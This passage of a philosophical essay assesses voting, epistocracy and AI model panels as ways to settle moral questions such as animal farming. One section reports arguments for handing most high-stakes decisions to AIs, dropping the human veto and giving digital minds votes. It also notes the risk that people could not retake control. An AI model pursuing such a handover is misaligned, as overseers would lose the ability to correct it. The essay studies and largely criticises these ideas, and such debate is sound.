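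John Stuart Mill's version avoids that reply because it keeps many perspectives while giving extra weight to knowledge. In the nineteenth century he proposed giving every qualified citizen at least one vote and educated people more than one. Estlund accepts that a better-educated public would govern more wisely, but denies that the educated part of an unequally educated public must be wiser than the rest.

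Suppose people without much schooling have an average competence of 0.56 on some class of questions, and schooling raises a person's competence by 0.05. Suppose also that the people who get schooling come mostly from a privileged class, whose prejudices lower their competence by 0.08. Their average is then 0.56 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.53. Giving them extra votes would make the electorate less accurate, even though schooling has made each of them more competent.

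Estlund calls this the demographic objection. An epistocrat could respond by proposing to give extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matches the population in race, class and sex. Estlund replies that the people in this sample might still differ from everyone else in ways that nobody can measure, such as hidden racism, or that nobody has thought of. He does not claim that they do, but given how often privileged groups have misused power, he thinks a reasonable person could suspect it. Under the acceptability requirement, a reasonable suspicion is enough to block the proposal.

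The obvious reply is that equal voting is open to similar suspicions, because an uneducated majority might have hidden biases too. Estlund agrees that nobody can defend equal votes by claiming that ordinary people, or even victims of injustice, have special insight. But he thinks equality is the default, because giving some people more voting power subjects the rest to them in an additional way, which needs its own justification.

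Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, rejects that default in *Against Democracy* (2016). He also compares voters with a jury. He argues that it would be unjust to enforce a verdict if the jurors ignored the evidence or convicted out of prejudice, because a defendant has a right to a competent jury. Election results likewise affect people's lives and liberty, and people cannot opt out of them. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, and that we should consider replacing democracy with some form of epistocracy if it would perform better.

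Brennan's argument has a premise about accuracy, that many voters are badly informed and biased, and one about legitimacy, that nobody should have to submit to incompetent decisions. Better evidence about voters could settle only the first. Brennan is right that equal voting also involves rule by some over others, since the majority coerces the minority. Estlund's default is more plausible as a claim about fixed ranks, because under equal voting anyone may be in the majority next time, while people with fewer votes are at a disadvantage in every election.

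Under one of Brennan's proposals, everyone casts one vote, takes a short test of political knowledge and states their age, sex, income and other characteristics. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. This deals with the demographic objection for every characteristic on the form, but people who know more may still differ from the rest in ways the form misses. The proposal also gives great power to whoever writes the test. Landemore's argument suggests a further problem, because a test can cover only the knowledge its writers expect to matter. A test on farming policy might ask about egg prices and leave out how hatcheries treat male chicks.

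Hall, in a dissertation from Arizona State University, argues that a system can escape Estlund's objection by reducing the power of the ignorant instead of raising the power of experts. The two are hard to distinguish, because only relative voting power affects the result. If 40 ignorant voters get half a vote each and 60 informed voters get one vote each, the winner is always the same as if the ignorant voters got one vote each and the informed voters got two. Hall may still be right that reasonable people find it easier to agree on who is ignorant than on who is wise. But Estlund has already considered a simple version of Hall's approach, the literacy test. He accepts that literacy helps people govern well, but points out that such tests in the American South excluded poor black voters, whose experience of injustice the electorate could not easily replace.

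## Whether the democratic arguments carry over to AI deliberators

Estlund's and Landemore's arguments for letting many people decide depend on several facts about citizens, some of which are not true of AI systems. For example, using a literacy test to exclude people from voting wrongs them, but a developer can drop a weak language model from a panel without wronging anyone, at least if models have no interests of their own.

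### Ranking models without insulting anyone

Estlund opposes giving the wise extra votes because a reasonable person could doubt any group's claim to be wiser. Nobody has to treat models as equals, so whoever runs a panel could test them, give the best ones more weight and leave out the rest. But there is no accepted test for contested moral questions. A tester who drops a model because its answers support animal farming is using her own answer as the standard, and a farmer could fairly complain that she has excluded his view. Estlund's objection then applies to the tester's claim to be wiser than the farmer.

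In a follow-up essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to find good moral judges without already knowing the right answers. In one, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The method relies on most people finding it easier to recognise good philosophy than to write it, which they do. But each generation of graders could introduce a mistake that all later ones inherit. If each has a 95 per cent chance of choosing successors at least as sound as itself, ten generations in a row will succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. Fin Moorhouse, who discussed the plan with Bentham's Bulldog on a Forethought podcast, also doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

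The other proposal comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI. Developers would train AIs to reason by different methods, such as giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would find out which methods do best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the AIs that use those methods moral questions. The essay concedes that a method could succeed in those fields and fail in ethics, where good reasoning may not help anyone who starts from the wrong intuitions. For example, a model could forecast egg prices accurately while giving no weight to hens' pain.

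### What copies have to contribute

Citizens can improve a decision because each knows things about her own life that others don't. Estlund illustrates this with the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches a different part of the animal. Copies of one model all have the same information, so even when two runs disagree about hen farming, neither has information about hens that the other lacks.

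Many runs of a model can still turn up rare considerations, just as a large assembly can include rare perspectives, but the runs cannot supply facts about someone's life that nobody has written down.

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, gives a fuller account of ADEPT, the simulated ethics committee that debated how to allocate ventilators. The character who spoke for disabled patients objected that researchers had validated the patient-ranking scores only on people without disabilities. An inclusive committee should hear such objections, but Zohny warns that someone would need to check whether the claim is true. A real disabled patient could also have described how her own doctors treated her.

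A panel's operator could make its members more like citizens by giving them different evidence. One copy might read a farm's veterinary records while another interviews its workers. The members would then have different information to share, and Estlund's argument for discussion would apply much better. The citizens' advantage is also smaller than usual on animal farming, because farmers can describe their livelihoods but no voter has experienced life as a farmed animal.

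### Stuffing the panel

Anyone with enough computing power can add members to an AI panel, whereas a country's population is largely fixed, although legislatures do change who may vote. Suppose that ten different models consider animal farming, and six answer "wrong" and four "permissible". An egg producer then adds copies of one of the four, and every copy gives the same verdict as the original. The last column of the table shows how often the panel would be right over many questions, assuming that the ten original models err independently, each is right 70 per cent of the time and a coin toss settles ties.

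| Copies added | Votes for "wrong" | Votes for "permissible" | Accuracy over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 6 | 13 | 0.70 |

Three copies are enough to reverse the verdict. With nine copies, the copied model has ten votes against nine for all the others, so its answer always wins and the panel is only as accurate as that one model. The producer can do this without tampering with any model or persuading anyone.

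Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the same problem for minds that can duplicate themselves. They argue that if people could do this, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible rule is that anyone who makes copies must share her vote with them. Under this rule, each of the ten models on the panel would share one vote with its copies, and the result would stay at six to four.

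That rule might be unfair if the copies were people. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among copied human minds, one commenter argues that giving every copy a vote would lead to severe limits on copying, because existing voters would fear being outnumbered. The likely alternative is a society in which most copies have no vote. If the models on a panel are only tools, however, making them share a vote is not unfair.

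A developer could get around the rule by retraining a copy slightly and entering it as a new model. The panel could then give less weight to models that make the same mistakes, but Kohli's trial of such weights had mixed results. Estimating the weights also requires questions with known answers.

Someone can change the result by leaving models out as well as by adding them. If 30 models split 18 to 12 over whether an act is wrong or permissible, a person who has seen their verdicts can choose ten with the same verdict, whichever verdict that person prefers. It would therefore help to fix the membership, the question's wording and the counting method before anyone sees a verdict, and to have somebody with no stake in the answer choose the members.

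### Who has a right to a say

People have a claim to a vote partly because governments coerce them, whether or not their votes improve decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could have such a claim. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds mattered morally as much as people do, and multiplied quickly, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control the government, including its rules on property and welfare payments. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) adds that current human norms may not always suit minds so different from ours.

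An AI panel lacks authority over people whether or not AI models have a claim to a say. If they have no claim, their votes are like readings from an instrument, which cannot authorise a law however accurate it is. If they do have a claim, so do people, and a panel made up only of AIs would leave them out. Inferring that the panel should rule because it knows best would be the expert/boss fallacy.

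The authority would therefore have to come from the people the decision affects. An electorate could approve a panel's rules, the subjects it may decide and the date its powers expire, just as Landemore would have voters approve the lottery for a citizens' assembly. This approval would give the panel a right to decide but would not make it more accurate. It also would not answer every complaint about a verdict on farming, because the verdict would also affect hens, which cannot give their approval.

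### Personas, rival developers and moral parliaments

ADEPT creates variety by giving one model several characters to play. Each character has a guiding principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and a list of arguments it must avoid. All six members of both panels ran on OpenAI's o3. Characters like these can raise considerations that the model might otherwise miss, but their votes are much less informative.

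Whoever chooses the characters on an AI panel can fill it with supporters of one side without copying any model. Both ADEPT panels chose a policy that ranks patients by their chances of survival and breaks ties by lottery. On the first panel, the two dissenters, a nurse and a consequentialist (who judges policies by their results), wanted to be able to move a ventilator from a patient who was getting worse to someone else. Zohny could have replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist, who both supported the lottery, with two more consequentialists. If they had voted like the first one and nobody else had changed sides, the dissenters would have won four to two.

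The characters were also inconsistent. On the first panel, the consequentialist claimed that moving ventilators would save six to nine more people than never moving them. On the second, it put figures on lawsuits, lost public trust and staff trauma, and switched to the lottery. Zohny found no explanation of where the new figures came from and called the reasoning "adaptively convenient". He also suggested that the lottery may have won twice because o3 itself leans towards policies that look fair or uncontroversial.

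Researchers could check this by giving the same characters to a different model, and by asking o3 the question without any characters. If changing the model changed the verdict but changing the characters didn't, the six votes would be worth little more than one. The Uehiro Oxford Institute also raises the problem of who decides whether a character represents a view fairly, and suggests peer review. People who hold the view would be good reviewers.

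Using models from rival developers makes it harder for one person to control every vote. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that before governments let AIs carry out a plan, they could require the leading models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on it, with outside investigators checking for collusion. This is a good defence against a company that trains its model to favour the company, because the other models could refuse. It is a weaker defence against moral error, since the models learned from much of the same text. Requiring unanimity also favours existing practices, so farming would continue as it is if the models could not agree about it.

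Another proposal is a moral parliament, in which the seats belong to moral theories. Bentham's Bulldog would have AIs follow one if there turn out to be no moral facts, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, 50 per cent of the seats go to the view that we should maximize total welfare, 30 per cent to views that give little or no weight to creating additional happy people, and 20 per cent to the view that a new life makes the world better only if that life is good enough.

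Copying a model doesn't add seats to such a parliament. But nobody knows what people would believe after ideal reflection, so whoever allocates the seats has great power over the result.

The members of a moral parliament are not all trying to find the same answer, so jury theorems don't apply to its votes. Its advantage is that members can bargain. Suppose theories that permit animal farming have 60 per cent of the seats and theories that condemn it have the rest. A vote between "wrong" and "permissible" gives the minority nothing. But if the members negotiate over policy, the majority might agree to ban cages, which matters little to it and a great deal to the minority, in return for support on another issue.

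Under simple majority rule, though, a bloc with 60 per cent of the seats has no need to bargain. Under one version of the proposal, the delegates therefore negotiate as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The majority then has a 40 per cent chance of losing, which gives it a good reason to compromise.

### The case for handing decisions to reflective AIs

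Bentham's Bulldog argues for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, and his case doesn't depend on counting votes. Like MacAskill, he thinks our society is probably making serious moral mistakes, and he argues that good advice won't be enough to correct them. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. If a superintelligent adviser told people that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency, most would probably ignore the advice. Since people tend to accept the corrections they mind least, they may be left with the errors they most want to keep.

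AIs might deliberate better than people because developers can train them to be compassionate and honest, whereas evolution selected people for reproducing. They may also come to reason better than anyone alive, and quickly enough to keep up with technology that changes faster than people can deliberate.

He would hand over decisions to AIs only if there were strong evidence that they were not secretly pursuing other goals. They should also have stable preferences but revise them for good reasons, be willing to hold moral views that people don't hold, and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. He wants them to keep reflecting after they take over, so that they do not lock in their first conclusions.

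One participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange with the AI researcher known as Davidad, is more optimistic about existing systems, arguing that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models stopped merely mirroring human values and began to grasp what it means to be good. If so, a panel would be almost unnecessary, because one copy would judge about as well as a thousand. But existing tests could not easily distinguish such a model from one that imitates thoughtful people well.

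Bentham's Bulldog rejects the compromise of keeping a human veto. If AIs judge better than people, he argues, a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But Carlsen has won tournaments, and no moral reasoner has a comparable record. A veto can also be worth having even when the AIs are more accurate. Suppose 90 per cent of their proposals are right, and people veto 30 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, the veto blocks 27 right ones and 6 wrong ones. The veto is worthwhile if a wrong proposal does more than four and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, which is quite possible when a decision cannot be undone.

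Popular resistance is also weak evidence that an AI is right, because people would resist a terrible moral mistake as well as a moral discovery that demanded great sacrifices.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that digital minds may one day vastly outnumber them, so denying those minds power would disenfranchise far more. He thinks giving digital minds political rights would be a good way to hand over power. People might keep control of the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. He also finds it plausible that voting is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions, and points out that citizens already delegate most political decisions to representatives.

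But voters can remove their representatives, so electing them is quite different from a permanent handover. Giving votes to digital minds would also make panel stuffing a way to take over a country, since a company could manufacture a billion loyal voters. Bentham's Bulldog wants strict regulation of who may build AIs, but whoever wrote the regulations would then be choosing the electorate.

The disagreement with Estlund is partly about whether better decisions can make up for the loss of self-government. Estlund allows that they might if enough were at stake, so he could accept handing decisions to AIs in an extreme emergency. But he would first need good grounds for thinking that the AIs would decide much better than people, and getting those grounds requires a test of moral judgment.

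### Advising and deciding

A panel that only gives advice can be useful without being very accurate, because readers can accept one of its arguments and reject its verdict. Zohny intends ADEPT to be advisory in this way and describes its outputs as prompts for human reflection. A panel that decides needs evidence that it is reliable on the kind of question it will face, authorisation from the people it will bind, and some way for them to appeal.

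An assembly of citizens with AI advisers avoids several difficulties of an all-AI panel. Its members know their own circumstances, nobody can copy them, and other voters can authorise them. Zohny cites an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts a group's statement from its members' opinions and takes account of the minority's criticisms. People rated its statements as fairer and better than those written by human mediators.

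The main danger is that everyone relies on the same adviser. If 150 citizens read one AI-written summary, a mistake in it can mislead most of them, just as an opinion leader's errors can spread through an electorate. The citizens could limit this risk by recording their own verdicts before they see any advice, and by splitting into groups that consult different models.

Advice can also become, in effect, a decision. A minister who hears that a panel voted 900 to 100 may find it hard to justify doing the opposite, even if all thousand verdicts came from one model. She would be better off if the panel's report left out the count, gave the best arguments on each side and explained how similar the panel's members were.

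Some decisions may come too fast for people to approve individually, but people could still set limits in advance and review the results. For example, a parliament could let a panel change the rules on housing hens during an outbreak of bird flu, but make every change lapse after 30 days unless parliament votes to keep it.

If a handover happens early, Bentham's Bulldog would like people to be able to reverse it through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. That would protect people only if they could still enforce the result. If AIs ran the courts, the police and the power supply, people might be unable to take back control even if they had a legal right to it.

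## Dissenting minorities and moral progress

Being able to reverse a decision matters most when nearly everyone was wrong at the time, as they were about slavery for most of history. Condorcet was an exception. He published a tract against slavery in 1781, four years before his theorem. The Prindle Institute for Ethics lists the tract in its notes to a podcast on abolition. A French vote on slavery that year would probably have gone against him.

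### The objection from history

Cases like this suggest an argument against settling moral questions by majority vote.

1. On slavery, the standing of women and several other questions, the view that people now consider correct began with a few.
2. While they were few, a majority vote would have gone against them.
3. A larger vote would only have made the wrong result look more certain, as Condorcet's theorem implies when voters are worse than chance.
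4. Some of today's moral questions are probably like these.
5. So a large majority on a moral question today may only confirm an error of the time.

An 1867 vote in the House of Commons illustrates the second premise. John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed letting women vote on the same terms as men, and the House rejected the idea by 196 votes to 73.

Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) gives two arguments for the fourth premise. One, which is close to MacAskill's, is that almost every past society committed serious wrongs without knowing it, so ours probably does too. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people.

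His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure of each of 15 independent claims, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe and that our prisons are not one. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, which leaves a 54 per cent chance that at least one is false. The result depends heavily on the claims being independent. If they are all true or all false together, the chance of a mistake is only 5 per cent, but if no two of them can be false at once, it is 75 per cent. Williams thinks 54 per cent is too low, because a full list would be longer and many possible mistakes exclude one another, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. However, beliefs that people absorb from one culture may be wrong together, which would lower the figure.

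His list includes animal farming. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is as bad as killing a million people. But he lists mistakes in opposite directions, so his argument gives no general reason to side with the minority on any particular question. He also warns that the worst mistake may concern something nobody has thought to ask about, which a panel would therefore never vote on.

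### Mill's case for hearing minorities

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should not silence an opinion even if nearly everyone rejects it. The opinion may be true or, as he thought more common, contain part of a truth that the majority has missed. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. Mill did not believe that truth always survives persecution. He thought its real advantage was that someone would generally rediscover it in a later age.

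Mill's argument is against silencing minorities, not against voting. He accepted that people have to act on their best judgment, and thought they could do so with some confidence as long as everyone was free to prove them wrong. He could accept a panel that follows the majority's verdict, provided the minority's reasoning stays available for others to take up.

The history of abolition casts some doubt on Mill's hope that suppressed truths will be rediscovered. In its notes to an interview with the historian Christopher Brown, 80,000 Hours reports that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, and slaves sometimes attacked it, but no moral campaign against it lasted or succeeded before the British one in the 1700s. If people reliably rediscovered moral truths, we would expect several such campaigns over thousands of years. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the British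 campaign to a group that formed in the late 1780s, in circumstances that the American Revolution had helped create.

The British campaign against the slave trade spread fast. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes many petitions to Parliament and a boycott of sugar grown by slaves. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution slowed the campaign, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. The result of a vote on the trade would therefore have depended on when it was held and who took part. The general public might well have condemned the trade years before Parliament did.

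### The minorities nobody remembers

The famous cases of moral progress are a poor sample for judging how often majorities are wrong. People usually call a change moral progress when a correct view replaces a mistaken one that most people held. In every such case, a vote before the change would have given the wrong answer, even if majorities are rarely wrong. Minorities have also campaigned to close theatres and stop Sunday trains, but few people now cite them as pioneers.

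Majority voting can have an excellent record overall and still be useless for finding moral mistakes that most people make. Suppose 100 minorities each challenge the prevailing view on a different moral question, and five of them are right. A panel that always sides with the majority is right on 95 questions but misses all five of the majority's mistakes. Always siding with the minority would catch those five but get the other 95 questions wrong.

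The figure of five in 100 is invented. To estimate the real one, historians would have to list the moral dissenters of a period, whether or not their views were later accepted, and then decide who had been right.

It may be worth examining what dissenting minorities say even if they are rarely right. If one challenge in 20 is right, examining all of them is worthwhile as long as the benefit of finding a correct one is more than 20 times the effort of examining one. Finding a mistake on the scale of slavery plainly meets that condition. This is a reason to read the minority's arguments, but it doesn't justify adopting the minority's verdict.

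### People who had no vote

Defenders of majority voting can reply that the votes in these examples left out the people being wronged. Women had no vote in 1867, and enslaved people had no say over slavery. In late eighteenth-century Jamaica, about nine in ten people were enslaved, so a vote of all adults would presumably have ended slavery there at once.

The reply works less well where the victims are a minority. In the United States in 1860, about one person in eight was enslaved. Even if they had all voted against slavery, about 43 per cent of everyone else would have had to join them to form a majority. Including everyone also cannot protect animals or future generations, because they cannot vote.

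People who resist their own enslavement may not think slavery is wrong in general, so some of their votes against it would have been self-interested. But a jury theorem depends on whether voters give the right answer, whatever their motives. Self-interest is a problem when it leads most voters the same way, as it did when the electorate was largely people who profited from a practice or took it for granted.

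### Judging a change by how it came about

The objection from history has a further problem, because nearly everyone now condemns slavery. Someone who thinks majorities are no guide to moral truth cannot cite today's majority as evidence that the majority who once accepted slavery were wrong, so they need some other reason to call abolition progress.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) looks for evidence of moral progress in how people change their norms. If they did so by learning or discovering something, that is evidence of progress, and it doesn't assume our own values are correct. She identifies two such processes, reducing bias and trying out new ways of living to see how they work.

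She is most concerned about the tendency of powerful people to confuse their own interests with what is right. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a short account of one of her lectures, retells her example of John Newton, the slave-ship captain who became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace". He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade, and he looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. His own reflection had not been enough, which suggests that neither solitary reflection nor voting can be relied on to correct this bias.

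In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. Her examples are Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried systems of free labour after slavery. The freed people contested the terms of their work, and she considers this critical to how their societies came to understand freedom.

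This way of identifying progress is fallible. Social movements can be reactionary, as the Bath account notes, and people may learn the wrong lesson from an experiment. The method may also cover only part of morality. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson takes a contractualist approach and concentrates on what people owe one another. Hens, for example, cannot help interpret an experiment in farming. A region could still ban cages for some years and see whether farms closed or food prices rose, which would test some of the factual claims behind people's moral views.

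A panel of language models can read about such experiments but cannot live through one, so anyone who relies on a panel instead of trying things out loses evidence that more votes cannot replace.

### Whether models inherit today's majorities

Language models do not own slaves or eat meat, so they lack some of the motives that misled past electorates. But they may have learned the excuses that people with those motives wrote down. When most passages about roast chicken treat eating it as unremarkable, a model trained to predict text learns to treat it that way too.

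However, people who write at length about a moral question are not typical of the population. Philosophers who publish on animal farming are probably more critical of it than the average shopper, and a model may draw mainly on their work when asked an explicit moral question. Training on human ratings then adds the opinions of the raters and the company's policies. A model may therefore reflect several majorities, and the wording of a question could determine which one its answer reflects.

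The evidence from driving dilemmas is mixed on whether models inherit people's moral opinions. Before debating, the five models in Todorov and colleagues' study closely matched people on saving humans over animals, but not on whether obeying the law should matter. We would expect the agreement about animals if the models had inherited people's opinions, but they could also have reached the same view by reasoning.

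A historical test could be more informative. Developers could train a series of models on texts from before 1700, 1750, 1800 and 1850, and ask each one many times whether slavery is wrong. If the share of answers condemning it rose well before public opinion changed, minority verdicts from current models might give early warning of moral mistakes. If the share only followed public opinion, a panel of such models would probably have endorsed slavery when the public did. The test would be hard to run, since the earliest models would have little text to learn from, and free people wrote most of what survives.

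### What a split can show

If 50 of a thousand runs dissent, they may be ahead of their time, like the first abolitionists, or they may just be mistaken. Mistakes alone produce plenty of dissent. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side. Even a panel of 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will be visibly split about 61 per cent of the time. In a very large panel, the share who dissent approaches the error rate, so if each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent will dissent.

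If advisers' accuracy is below 0.8, adding more of them eventually makes a visible split at least as likely as a correct majority. This first happens with six advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. At 0.8 or above, it never happens. Frequent splits therefore do not show that voting has failed.

If advisers are independent and each is right with a known probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right depends only on *d*, the number of votes by which it leads:

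1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ].

If each adviser has a probability *p* = 0.7 of being right, a majority with a two-vote lead has a 0.845 probability of being right, whether the vote is 8 to 6 or 501 to 499. But such a close result among a thousand advisers would be a strong reason to doubt that *p* was 0.7.

On moral questions, the probability *p* that an adviser is right is unknown, and common causes may mislead most of the panel. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one in four chance that something has misled the advisers on a question. Each adviser is right with probability 0.3 if so, and 0.7 otherwise. The table shows how likely the majority of 14 advisers is to be right.

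| Split | If *p* is 0.7 | If *p* is 0.3 | For an observer unsure which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 6 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.67 |
| 10 to 4 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| 14 to 0 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.75 |

Any given split is equally likely whether each member has a 0.7 or a 0.3 chance of being right. Even a unanimous vote therefore leaves her only 75 per cent confident that the majority is right, the same confidence she had at the start that nothing had misled the panel. To become more confident, she would need evidence from outside the vote.

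Shared errors also make unanimous mistakes much more common. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. When the advisers are independent, they split visibly in about 95 per cent of cases and are all wrong in about one case in 20 million. With a latent correlation of 0.5, they split visibly in only 63 per cent of cases and are all wrong in about one in 66. Li and Hai measured a somewhat higher average correlation between models from different families.

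An unusually low rate of splits can therefore indicate shared errors. But easy questions also produce few splits, and working out how many to expect requires an estimate of the advisers' accuracy.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Counting votes gives no advantage to a minority that knows something the majority doesn't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that sometimes does. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people reject it.

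Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. A minority knows the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 60 per cent say yes, but the average prediction was 75 per cent. "No" then has 40 per cent of the vote, more than the predicted 25 per cent, so it wins.

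To see why this can work, suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would if it were not. People know these two figures but are unsure which situation they are in. Someone who gives a probability *w* to Philadelphia being the capital predicts a yes vote of

0.9w + 0.6(1 − w),

which is 75 per cent when *w* is one half. Unless people are certain, their predictions fall between 60 and 90 per cent. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote of 60 per cent is below the average prediction, and if it is the capital, the actual vote of 90 per cent is above it. In both cases the surprisingly popular answer is correct.

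Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. People answered questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of paintings and other works. Overall, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge.

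The art test shows how a shared assumption can lead a majority to the wrong answer. Because expensive works are rare, people tend to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals got this right only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule partly corrects this by accepting the higher price when only about 25 per cent of people vote for it.

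None of the 490 items was a moral question. Prelec and colleagues also point out that the rule is limited by what people know, so it can fail if their evidence is misleading. A dishonest voter could help her answer by predicting that few people will choose it, although paying people for accurate predictions and honest answers can discourage this.

The rule has a deeper problem in ethics. It works for Philadelphia because more people would vote yes if the city were the capital, and people have some idea how many more. It is far from clear that more people in 1750 would have approved of slavery if it had been permissible. If their opinions followed custom and self-interest, they would have voted the same way whatever the moral truth was. The difference between votes and predictions would then show only how well people knew one another's opinions.

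The rule favours minorities whose size people underestimate over those whose size they overestimate, whichever is right. For instance, if 5 per cent of voters in 1750 had condemned slavery when people expected 1 per cent to do so, the rule would have given the right answer, that slavery was wrong. But if 3 per cent of people thought all music sinful and everyone expected 1 per cent, the result would be that all music is sinful. If 5 per cent condemned animal farming and people expected 10 per cent, the result would be that it is permissible.

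Copies of one model also fit the rule poorly because, unlike the voters who know about Harrisburg, no copy has information the others lack. Different models might fit it better, and researchers could test this on questions with known answers.

### Recording and judging the minority's case

In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote a dissent that opponents of segregation could still cite in 1954, when the Court unanimously ruled against segregated schools. If the judges had published only the vote count, his argument would have had far less influence.

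An AI panel could likewise publish a written opinion for each side. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that when a minority of advisers identifies a possible serious risk, the warning should stay visible even if the system gives a single combined answer. No one could read every dissent from a panel of a thousand, so somebody would have to select or summarise them. A model that agrees with the majority might summarise the minority's case badly, so it would be safer to give the job to a dissenting run or to a person who holds the minority view. Mill similarly thought that people should hear an argument from those who actually believe it.

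Readers would then need to judge the arguments without being swayed by the vote count. They could read the best case for each side, at about the same length, before learning how the panel voted. They could also test for bias by changing who benefits. A reader who accepts an argument for farming hens could ask whether she would accept it from a more intelligent species that wanted to farm people. If not, she has to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

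This kind of review would not guarantee progress. A persuasive argument may be unsound, as debates between models suggest, and readers may share the majority's blind spot. Williams also stresses that a moral discovery achieves nothing until it reaches people who can act on it. He worries that good ideas don't reliably win in public debate, and notes that many people still reject evolution and human-caused climate change, though nearly all experts accept both.

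### Keeping decisions reversible

If a majority may be wrong in a way that nobody can yet detect, it should avoid binding its successors. Williams's main example is the Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to keep slave states in the Union. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have turned out to be wrong.

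He recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it. Suppose a mistaken policy comes up for review every ten years, and each review has a 50 per cent chance of correcting it. The mistake will last 20 years on average, instead of indefinitely. But reviews also put good policies at risk. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of ending a good policy, the policy has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten reviews. More frequent reviews therefore make sense mainly where people are less sure they are right.

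Legal power to change a practice is not enough if the change is too expensive. If Americans decided that eating animals was wrong, about half a million meat-processing workers would need new jobs, and farmers would have to replace feed crops with vegetables. Williams therefore wants societies to save for moral emergencies as they do for military ones, and to build institutions that are easy to change. He would consider large sacrifices for faster intellectual progress, including some loss of privacy and less medical care for the elderly. He concedes that such measures could themselves be moral mistakes.

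Repealing a policy does not always undo the harm it caused. A parliament can repeal a law that permits animal farming, but it cannot bring back the animals already killed. The operator of an AI panel could allow for this by accepting a modest majority for a trial that people can stop, while refusing to treat any majority, however large, as sufficient for an irreversible decision.
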